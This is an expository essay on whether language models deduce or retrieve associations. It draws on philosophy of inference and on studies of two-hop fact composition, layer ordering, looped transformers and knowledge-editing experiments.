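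The 2025–26 successors mostly measure how closely a model's predictions resemble an n-gram model's. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close it is in meaning to its context. That figure is the maximum across snapshots, and the words came from ordinary sentences, where there is little to reason about. Larger models also moved further from the statistics of short n-grams during training.

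Other comparisons give similar results. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a correlation with 5-gram scores of 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the models closest to n-grams best predict how long people look at each word. They propose this as the reason stronger models have become worse predictors.

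N-gram models have improved too. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) describes a hierarchical n-gram model that kept improving as it grew, while shallow transformers levelled off. The contexts were 32 tokens long, however, which is too short for most arguments. *The COUNT* (2026) instead makes n-grams a component of the model. It feeds a transformer the most frequent continuations from a fixed table and leaves the rest to the network.

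### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

A more sweeping argument starts from the training procedure. A kernel machine is a method that keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them. Its prediction for an input x is

y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

where K measures how similar x is to each training example. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, ends up with a formula of this form. He describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data", and concludes that a network's weights are in effect its training examples laid on top of one another.

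The proof is short. At each instant of training, every example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The push also changes the prediction for x, by an amount that depends on how far the two inputs rely on the same weights in the same way. Mathematically, this is the dot product of the two gradients, the lists of numbers that say how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives

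K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt

and the final prediction is the initial one plus a contribution from every training example.

The theorem has technical limits, some of which Domingos points out. It assumes infinitely small training steps, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) showed in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the finite steps used in practice add an error term. Domingos left open whether the result holds for more elaborate forms of gradient descent. The numbers aᵢ also depend on x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed, and Courtois and colleagues find this dependence "difficult to interpret". *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) gives a cleaner result for a single linear layer, writing it directly as a function of its training inputs in a form closely related to attention.

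Even if we set aside all the technical objections, the theorem doesn't show that networks can only handle inputs close to their training examples. Suppose a model with one weight, y = wx, starts at w = 0 and learns from two examples: input 1 gives 2, and input 2 gives 4. Gradient descent takes w to 2. For an input of 1,000, the model correctly predicts 2,000, even though 1,000 is very far from both training inputs. In the kernel formula, the first example contributes 400 to this prediction and the second contributes 1,600. Comparing 1,000 with the two training examples and applying the rule "double it" are therefore two descriptions of the same arithmetic.

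Domingos comes close to this point when he notes that inputs can be far apart and still count as similar under K, giving the peaks of a wave as an example. Similarity here can mean that two inputs need the same treatment, and a network that has learned a general procedure will treat many unlike inputs the same way.

Courtois and colleagues agree with Domingos on the practical conclusion. Their networks solved simple tasks perfectly, but when recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on shapes too different from those in training. Yet the theorem holds for every network trained this way, whether it succeeds or fails, so we can't use it to identify which networks have learned a rule.

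### A lookup at every step

A computer also works by reading memory. In Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, the machine retrieves an instruction from a table at every step. It looks up its current state and the symbol in front of it, and the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With a suitable table, such a machine can run any algorithm, producing results that the table doesn't contain.

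School addition works in the same way. To add two long numbers, a person goes column by column and recalls facts such as 7 + 8 = 15. There are 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carried 1, so 200 remembered entries are enough to add any two numbers. Nobody has memorised the sums of all the roughly 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers. The procedure is an algorithm because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, through the carry.

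Each layer of a transformer also computes its queries and keys from the results of the layers below. An induction head, for example, depends on a key that an earlier head has built. If a prompt contains the two facts about Russ and Hay, one lookup can go from Russ to Hay, and a later one can use Hay as its query to find Showing.

This shows that the design allows a model to add or to follow such a chain, not that any given model has learned to do so. Researchers have to look inside particular models to see which circuits they use. Still, anyone who says a model retrieves should say what it retrieves. A model that has stored whole sums will fail on most new pairs of numbers, while one that has stored the 200 entries and the way to use them will succeed on new pairs until it makes a mistake or runs out of steps.

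## How does a chain of associations differ from a deduction?

Adding two long numbers involves recalling one thing after another, and so does letting one's thoughts drift from salt to pepper to sneezing. But the addition ends in a correct sum, while the drifting could have ended anywhere. Philosophers and psychologists were debating what explains this difference long before language models existed. They were discussing people, but most of their proposals also apply to machines.

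### What an association is

Associationism is the theory that one thought follows another because the thinker's past experience has linked them. Thomas Hobbes looked for patterns in "mental discourse" in the seventeenth century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*. David Hume's version, from the 1730s, became the classic one. Hume held that ideas are linked by resemblance, contiguity (nearness in time or place), and cause and effect. A portrait makes us think of the person in it, one room of a house makes us think of the next, and a wound makes us think of pain.

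In the simplest version of the theory, a link grows stronger the more often two things occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes how psychologists detect such links. People who have just read "mouse" may recognise "cursor" faster than "toaster". A link can also be stronger in one direction. "Salt" brings up "pepper" more readily than the reverse, because people usually hear the words in that order. "Toucan" brings up "green" more readily than the reverse, because "green" has many other links. An n-gram model is an almost pure associationist system, since it contains only counts of which words followed which.

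When a person associates salt with pepper, the idea of one directly causes the idea of the other. The association is not a belief that salt contains pepper, or that pepper is present wherever salt is, so nobody who tastes salt in a soup infers that the cook added pepper. Likewise, thinking "birds" and then "fly" is not yet thinking that birds fly. Philosophers call this the problem of predication, and versions of it go back to Kant. It is serious for associationism because a premise must be capable of being true or false, and a pair of linked ideas is neither.

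Associations don't respond to reasons. Even if someone offered you $50,000, you couldn't stop associating salt with pepper by reflecting that the two have nothing to do with each other. You would need repeated experience of one without the other, a process psychologists call extinction. Beliefs do respond to reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2018), imagine someone who learns that bananas are really red and that every yellow one they ever saw was part of an elaborate prank. That person would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

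A chain of associations can lead to almost any thought. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone notices that a coffee shop is cold and then thinks that Russia should annex Idaho, perhaps only because they associate Idaho with cold.

### Why truth preservation is not enough

A deduction is one or more steps in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The philosopher David Hitchcock notes that introductory logic textbooks define "following from" this way and attribute the necessity to the argument's logical form. This definition covers only the relation between the premises and the conclusion, not how someone got from one to the other.

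An association can therefore match a valid argument even when no logical inference produced it. Suppose a student works through the same proof every day for a month. At first the student draws the conclusion because the premises have the right form. By the end, the premises may bring the conclusion to mind out of habit, as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. The argument is still valid, but if someone changed a premise so that the conclusion no longer followed, the student could still reach the same conclusion out of habit.

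Truth preservation is also too permissive a standard. The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*, a report on a talk by Hitchcock, describes how an argument can meet it trivially. If the premises contradict each other, they can't all be true, so they can't all be true while the conclusion is false. An argument also passes if its conclusion is necessarily true. "Snow is white, so 7 is a prime number" passes for this reason, although the colour of snow has no bearing on 7.

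### Matching the form

A more promising idea is that a reasoner has to respond to the form of the premises. The form "If P then Q; P; therefore Q", which logicians call modus ponens, is valid whatever P and Q are.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared two imaginary machines that both infer A from "A and B". One is a network of labelled nodes, in which activity in the node for "A and B" spreads to the node for "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The machines behave identically on this inference. But given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", the tape machine writes "A or B or C", whereas the network needs a new node and a new link. The labels don't affect how the network runs, so it would behave the same if its first node were relabelled "pepper".

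Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human minds resemble the tape machine because human abilities are systematic, meaning that each ability comes with related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that his cat is on hers. Inference should be systematic too, so we shouldn't find people who can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

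The same paper gives a reason why similarity can't replace form in a deduction. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same relation in both premises. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about whether turtles are slower than Ferraris, even though the two relations have the same logical properties. A system that matches premises by resemblance may often get such arguments right, but it isn't guaranteed to.

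Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, the attempt to model the mind as a network of simple connected units, from which today's language models descend. Connectionists replied that a network need not consist of unstructured nodes, and Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many attempts to give networks structured representations. Several more such models followed, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

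*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain why thought is systematic, their theory of the mind fails. If they explain it by building a symbol machine out of a network, they haven't offered the rival theory they wanted. Someone who claims that a language model reasons can accept the second option, because a network that implements a symbol machine infers by form, and Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network could implement one.

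Training can also produce some systematicity. In a 2023 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on many related tasks, and the networks then correctly interpreted new combinations of familiar elements. The 1988 argument is still good against any system made up of fixed links between unstructured items, but it doesn't establish whether a particular trained network is such a system.

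### What the Tortoise would not accept

A tape machine responds to form without understanding why its conclusions follow, and some philosophers think inference requires more than this. In *What is inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian considers someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and combines this with the knowledge that if it rained, the streets are wet. According to his Taking Condition, this person infers that the streets are wet only if they take the premises to support that conclusion and draw it for that reason. Otherwise, one thought has merely caused another. Boghossian limits the claim to conscious, voluntary reasoning, which may still be quick and easy.

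It is hard to say what "taking" could be. The obvious candidate is one more belief, namely that these premises support this conclusion. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), had already found the trouble with that idea. His Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof by Euclid:

(A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

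But the Tortoise won't accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, because it hasn't yet granted (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does. But it still hasn't granted (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so Achilles writes that down too. Months later he is still writing, with a thousand and one steps in his notebook and several million to come.

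Every rule that Achilles writes down becomes another premise, and adding premises doesn't produce the conclusion. At some point a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without first consulting a statement that permits the step. Computers work this way too. A program can store as many rules as fit in memory, but nothing happens until the processor applies one, which it does because of its wiring.

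Someone can know a rule without reasoning by it, or reason by it without being able to state it. If a language model recites modus ponens on request, we learn only that it can reproduce the sentence, which Lewis Carroll's Tortoise could also do while refusing to draw the conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about whether to keep the Taking Condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that Boghossian kept it and concluded that following a rule is a basic relation we can't analyse further, which might make reasoning as hard to explain scientifically as consciousness. Wright (2012) replied that we should drop the condition. *Against the Taking Condition* distinguishes it from weaker claims, such as that nobody can infer a conclusion from premises while taking them not to support it. In a later paper, Boghossian allows that quick inferences like the one about the rain seem to involve no state of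 taking, although an adult would be capable of one.

### Steps driven by form alone

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to distinguish inference from one thought merely setting off another, without requiring the thinker to have any view about the rule being followed. They propose that some rules are built into the mind. A rule is built in if, whenever a thought fits the rule's "if" part, the mind goes on to a thought that fits its "then" part, unless something interferes. They call these steps bare inferential transitions. The mind doesn't have to represent the rule anywhere, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

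A step from one thought to another is an inference only if the built-in rule behind it concerns nothing but how thoughts are put together from their parts. A mind that automatically went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not be inferring, because its rule would be about rain. One of their examples is a rule that takes any thought of the form "X is an [adjective] [noun]" to "X is a [noun]", and so leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow". The same rule would lead from "this is a toy cow" to "this is a cow". Both steps are inferences, but only the one about Bertha preserves truth, so their notion of inference is wider than deduction.

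They cite an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) as evidence that people take such steps without noticing. Participants read a sentence like "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to be aware of it. This made q easier to process, but flashing q didn't make p easier to process, although the sentence had brought both to mind. The result fits modus ponens, which allows only the step from p to q. It doesn't quite rule out association, because the sentence mentions p first, and links tend to be stronger in the order in which people learn them.

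On this account, a mind can have a rule and still break it often, because damage, distraction or limited memory can interfere. That is realistic, but it risks making the account untestable, since its defenders could blame any failure on interference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this explanation only when the interference comes from another system or from a lower level, such as the brain's wiring. Disliking where the conclusion leads doesn't count. The same problem arises with the language models that Yiu tested, which lost track of a changing state after a few dozen steps. The models may have reasoned with a general rule and made errors because the attention mechanism interfered, or training may have given them only habits that work on short problems and no general rule.

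### Socrates in a theorem prover

Theorem provers are programs that derive conclusions from premises by formal rules. They are the clearest candidates for machines that deduce, and they also retrieve something at nearly every step.

Suppose a theorem-proving program has stored the fact man(Socrates) and the rule man(x) → mortal(x), which expresses "all men are mortal". Here x is a variable that can stand for any name. The program searches for a rule whose "if" part matches a stored fact, and man(x) matches man(Socrates) if x stands for Socrates. It then replaces x with Socrates in the "then" part, which gives mortal(Socrates), and stores this result so that further rules can use it.

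In a person who has heard the syllogism often enough, "man" might simply bring up "mortal". The difference from deduction becomes clear when memory also contains another fact, such as god(Zeus). An associative system with Socrates, Zeus, man and god all active may well activate "mortal" too, but the links alone don't determine who is mortal. In the prover, x has to stand for the same individual throughout the rule, so the conclusion is about Socrates. Cognitive scientists call this variable binding, and it works just as well for a name that is new to the program.

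The prover's match is also all or nothing. A search for a man by resemblance might well return a statue of one, but statue(David) doesn't match man(x).

A prover also needs a way to choose its next step, because the rules of logic determine only which steps are valid. From P alone, a program can validly derive "P or Q", then "P or R", and so on forever without proving anything useful. Many provers therefore work backwards from a goal. To prove mortal(Socrates), they look for a rule that ends in mortal(x), and then try to prove man(Socrates). In an associative system, by contrast, the strongest link determines the next step.

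A proof could still be a deduction even if association guided every choice in it. A prover could pick each step by association and still reach only valid conclusions, as long as it picked from the steps that its rules permit. Mathematicians often seem to work like this, when a problem reminds them of an old theorem and they then check that the theorem applies.

Zhang (2026), in *Exploring the Inference Mechanism of Large Language Models*, distinguishes human reasoning from that of language models largely by its use of variables. People who see that 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 give 2 ≤ 5 can abstract the rule that A ≤ B and B ≤ C give A ≤ C, and apply it to any numbers. Zhang describes language models using a formal system devised by Chen Xiaoping, which has no variables and only one rule of inference. Roughly, a candidate for the next token ranks above another if it has stronger associations with all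 the preceding tokens. The conclusions depend mostly on the degrees of association, which serve as a vast stock of premises. Zhang still counts this as a kind of inference, because it leads from premises to a conclusion by a rule.

Chen's system fairly represents a model that only weighs associations between particular tokens, but at least some parts of real models do more than that. For instance, an induction head continues a repeated pattern regardless of which tokens make up the pattern, which is a simple use of variables.

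### Programs that reason by retrieval

Production systems use the prover's method, but their rules can have exceptions. Such a system stores if-then rules and keeps current facts in a working memory. In each cycle, it finds the rules whose conditions match the working memory, picks one and carries it out, which changes the working memory for the next cycle. From the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used production systems to model human problem solving.

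A rule might be "if a car won't start and its lights are dim, its battery is flat". The program applies the rule to a particular car by matching and filling in, exactly as a prover would. The conclusion follows from the rule and the facts, but it may be false because the rule is only a rule of thumb.

Case-based reasoning relies on particular examples instead. A program finds the stored case most like the new problem, adapts its solution, tests the result and stores it as another case. In the 1980s Kristian Hammond wrote CHEF, a program that devised Chinese recipes this way. When asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, it retrieved a recipe for beef with green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli. A simulation then predicted that liquid from the beef would make the broccoli soggy, so CHEF changed the recipe to cook them separately.

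CHEF's first draft is close to what Kambhampati means by approximate retrieval. Drafting the recipe this way was reasonable, so retrieval and reasoning aren't opposites. But it wasn't a deduction, because no resemblance between green beans and broccoli can guarantee that a recipe for one will work for the other. CHEF found the mistake only because it had a separate way to test the recipe.

### How people mix logic and association

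In 1996 the psychologist Steven Sloman argued that people have two systems of reasoning, an associative one that works by similarity and contiguity and one that follows rules. His main evidence was that people can feel drawn to an answer even while they believe a different one. For example, a whale still seems like a fish to someone who knows it is a mammal. In the most popular theories of this type, such as Kahneman's, the associative system is fast and unconscious.

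Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that fast, unconscious thinking has to be associative. They point out that people who suffer a harsh initiation to join a group tend to like it more than people who got in easily do. If only association were involved, the new members should connect the group with the unpleasant initiation and like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the new members instead reason unconsciously that they aren't stupid, but would be if they had gone through this for a mediocre group, so the group must be excellent.

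The content of an argument sways people's judgement of its logic. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from given premises. Participants accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

Beliefs seem to interfere less with judgements of simple arguments. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2011 study by Simon Handley and colleagues, in which people read modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They were faster and more accurate when judging the logic. When a valid argument had an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, people judged believability more slowly and less accurately, but their judgements of logic were hardly affected. People apparently apply modus ponens automatically, even when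 the task is only to say what they believe.

A system may be able to deduce even if an argument's content sways it. Many people in Evans's study accepted invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable, yet people in general can clearly manage modus ponens. A language model that does worse with strange content might likewise apply rules to simple forms of argument and rely on association for harder ones.

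### When a chain of associations is a deduction

Whether a series of retrievals is a deduction depends on what the system would have done with other premises. Suppose it concludes "Socrates is mortal" from "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal". If we replace "Socrates" with an invented name, the system should conclude that the person with that name is mortal. If we replace "mortal" with "made of glass", it should conclude that Socrates is made of glass, at least for the sake of argument. And if we replace "Socrates is a man" with "Socrates is a statue", it shouldn't conclude anything about his mortality. If the system answers "Socrates is mortal" every time, it didn't deduce its original answer from the premises, even though that answer was correct.

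A chain of links is a deduction only if every link depends on form. If a system derives that Socrates is mortal and then produces, by association, the true statement that he drank hemlock, that last step is not part of the deduction. How the system acquired its links doesn't matter. Someone can learn modus ponens through a thousand repetitions and then apply it to anything, while the student who repeats a proof every day infers at first but eventually just recites. The number of retrievals doesn't matter either, as the theorem prover illustrates.

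A system may also pass the test on some forms of argument and fail it on others, or pass only when the argument is short. The question about Russ and Hay needs only two links, and a model that deduces the answer should take account of a change in either fact.

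## Can a model join two stored facts without writing the steps down?

Working out where Russ's spouse was born takes two steps, so it is about the simplest deduction a language model could make from stored facts without writing anything down. On the retrieval account, the model should get it right mainly when some training text contained the answer or mentioned the two facts together. On the reasoning account, a model that has stored both facts and learned how such questions work should be able to combine them, whoever the people are.

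Questions about famous people are a poor test of whether a model can join two facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model might go through John Lennon to reach Yoko Ono, or it might have memorised her link to the song, since many texts mention them together. Sohee Yang and colleagues studied such shortcuts and found, in Balesni and colleagues' summary, that memorised answers explain most but not all of the models' success on two-hop questions without written steps. A more exact figure is hard to give because nobody can reliably find every text that contains an answer among trillions of tokens of training data.

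### Facts that no text had joined

Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing all the facts. They made up 693 triplets, each containing a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth, and fine-tuned four models on them: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained the two single facts as well as the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents. Every question and answer appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the facts, not just particular sentences.

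The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the 243 new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also checked the probability that Llama and Qwen gave to the right city, and found it was about the same as for cities that were the answers to other questions. As far as anyone could measure, these models hadn't combined the facts even partially.

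That result seems to clearly support the retrieval account, although models did combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model may link Russ directly to Showing while learning from a document that mentions both. When both facts are in the prompt, attention can fetch them from there, so the model doesn't need to have stored either one.

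Models also succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real, which is harder to explain as retrieval. Balesni and colleagues taught a model that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked it who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model often answered correctly. It had learned about Python's creator in pretraining and about this Kevin in fine-tuning, so no text could have connected the two. Defenders of the retrieval account can still say that the model retrieved each fact, but they also have to accept that it used the fact about Kevin to find the one about Python.

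### The first lookup has to finish early enough

A transformer works through its layers in order, so where it stores each fact matters. Suppose layer 20 stores the fact that Russ is married to Hay, and layer 10 stores the fact that Hay was born in Showing. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the model identifies Hay only at layer 20, after it has passed the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. Writing the steps down avoids this problem because the word "Hay" is then fed back in at the first layer.

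The chance placement of facts in layers can't fully explain the failures, though. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Models may also store some facts more than once, which would raise accuracy further.

They tested the explanation by forcing the right order on Llama 3. They trained only the lower layers, up to layer 12, on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but accuracy without written steps still didn't rise. They also penalized the model during training whenever the hidden state at layer 10 failed to represent the bridge entity, and this didn't work either. The right order is necessary, but these models evidently lacked something else.

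Anthropic found a working two-step lookup when it asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Many training texts must mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together, so a right answer wouldn't prove much by itself. But swapping Texas for California inside the model changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the later layers must have looked up the capital of whichever state they received. Deduction requires this kind of sensitivity to a changed premise.

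Models seem to follow the order of the steps less closely in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They read a hidden state by copying it into a different prompt and looking at what the model then wrote. They didn't see the order reversed on two-hop questions. But on four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, in the hidden state of the question's last token. The first bridge entity became readable only at layer 5.6, in the hidden state of the subject's name.

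Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall a broad range of related facts, including likely answers, and that later layers select among them. They compare the early recall to intuition and find that it influences the answer more in weaker models and on longer questions. These findings are close to what the retrieval account describes. But the questions were about real people and places, so a model could have learned from its training text to link some questions directly to their answers. The result shows that models use such shortcuts when they exist, but we can't infer from it how models answer without them.

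### Practice with the second step

To find out what the failing models lacked, other researchers trained small transformers from scratch, which let them control all the training text. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on invented facts and on two-hop statements that combined some of those facts. After long training, the models could answer new two-hop questions, but only when the bridge entity had already served as a bridge in the training statements.

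Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure to the second step. They taught an eight-layer transformer many single facts and gave it practice at combining only some of them. It eventually got every new question right when it had practised with both facts. Later in training, it also improved on questions where it had practised with only the second fact. When it hadn't practised with the second fact, it stayed near chance however long it trained.

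The model handled the first step surprisingly well, forming a representation of the bridge entity at layer 5. Zhang and colleagues replaced this with a representation of the same entity taken from a different fact, as if swapping "Hay" as Russ's spouse for "Hay" as somebody's neighbour. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. The model had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it, which a general procedure requires.

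The problem was in the upper layers. When a model learns from a single sentence that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers can do the whole lookup, and the upper layers only have to pass "Showing" on to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are used to identify Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace, which they never learned to do. Zhang and colleagues checked this by approximating the upper layers with a linear formula. From layer 5 onwards, the formula worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers had to do the second lookup.

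This would explain why Balesni's models failed on the 243 new questions, since they had learned the spouses' birthplaces only as single facts. It may also explain why a real second fact helped. Pretraining text mentions Python in so many ways that a model has probably learned to look up Python's creator in the upper layers, although nobody has checked the training text to confirm this.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit in ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small models on them. For some of these people, they added statements that combined two facts, such as when somebody's friend was born. The best GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who did not appear in fine-tuning. Models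 scored 1–2% on people who had never appeared in a combined statement, even when they recalled 97% of the single facts about those people.

Models trained only on statements that named the friend scored 2% on two-hop questions, even about the people in those statements. Statements that left out the friend's name raised the score to between 54% and 71%. Presumably, when the name was written down, the model could read it from the text and didn't need to learn to find it internally.

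Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. That seems right for these models, and it favours the retrieval account. Anyone who understood "find the friend, then the friend's birthday" wouldn't need new practice for each friend. But the largest models tested had 774 million parameters, and the training text was far less varied than the web.

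### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, one solution is to use the lower layers again. A looped transformer feeds the output hidden states of a stack of layers back into the same stack for another pass, so any fact available in the first pass is also available in the second. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model released in July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. It does as much computation as a 44-layer model but stores the weights for only 22 layers.

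Zhang and colleagues made their model's top four layers share weights with the bottom four and trained it again. The retrained model generalised on every type of two-hop question, including those with an unpractised second fact. They also tried a repair without shared weights, giving the upper layers extra training on single facts presented as hidden states instead of words. This also helped a great deal, although the extra training contained no two-hop examples. So the original model could combine facts, but it couldn't reach some of them from the layers where it needed them.

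But looping doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a small looped transformer that answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. They gave it only two to four two-hop sentences per fact, and they say a looped model can succeed with many more.

Zhang and Chen think the second pass failed because it received the bridge entity in an unfamiliar form. A single-fact sentence about Hay begins with the word "Hay", which enters the network as a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. In the second pass of a looped model, Hay is only part of a hidden state. Zhang and Chen therefore built three versions that turn the bridge entity back into its embedding between the passes, and two of them answered almost all the questions.

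They got that result by training the models to predict only the answers. Language models learn to predict every token, and when Zhang and Chen trained their models that way, the best version reached 78% on average and then got worse as training continued. During the decline, it could still recall both facts but was losing the ability to take the second step. A network whose design allows a general procedure can therefore learn that procedure and then lose it because the training rewards something else.

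### A fact the model can state but not use

Models can also go wrong on the first fact. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on changed facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated these facts correctly 97–100% of the time. But when the answer depended on a further fact, such as who is head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time. They often named the head of state of the old country.

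Shi used patching to find out why. Shi replaced the model's hidden state at the words in the question that stood for the new country with the state the original model forms when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. This raised accuracy in Qwen2.5 from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Accuracy rose to 35–45% in Llama 3 and to 45–51% in Qwen3. Patching in the old country or an unrelated one gave 20% at most, so the improvement came from supplying the right entity.

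In a separate patching test, inserting a country in the early or middle layers helped the model answer, but inserting it in the late layers didn't, because the second lookup was already under way. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the hidden states that this lookup uses. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and only 38% afterwards. Shi concludes that fine-tuning stores the fact as a word to output, whereas the next step needs an entity it can use as input.

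Shi then added a term to the training that pulls this hidden state towards the new entity. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose to 71%, even though the training included no two-hop questions. It had scored 54% on the same chains with its unedited facts. The additional penalty that Balesni and colleagues had tried was broadly similar, but according to Shi it pushed the hidden state towards the wrong target, either the word to be said or that word's embedding.

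Shi concludes that "the reasoning is intact and the writing is wrong". The patching results support this for the questions tested, where the models had learned the second fact in pretraining. The results don't cover the question about Russ, because Hay is also invented, and a model with a perfect representation of Hay might still be unable to look up her birthplace in its upper layers. Even with facts from pretraining, Qwen2.5 combined them correctly only 54% of the time, although it knew the great majority of the single facts.

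Models don't learn the skill quickly in pretraining, either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained dozens of models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of high-quality web text. The two-hop test gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. The answer was in the prompt, so the models didn't need any stored facts. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

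Nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. When asked directly for a birth year stated in the prompt, the same transformers were almost always right, even with the unrelated text.

A trillion tokens is not much by current standards, about a fifteenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Allen-Zhu also tested the models before any of the further training that commercial models receive. Still, the models had been trained on a vast amount of text involving relations between people, and they scored well on standard tests of knowledge. If learning to predict text automatically produced general reasoning, this is about the first place one would expect to see it. Allen-Zhu advises developers to include simple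 two-hop examples early in pretraining.

### What larger models can do

Models have become much better at answering two-hop questions without writing out the steps. One set of questions combines real facts that seldom appear together in text, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance.

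The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, they scored 17% and 46% on the two-hop questions. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the tester had to discourage it and mark any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could still have got through, but this is unlikely. Progress was also uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

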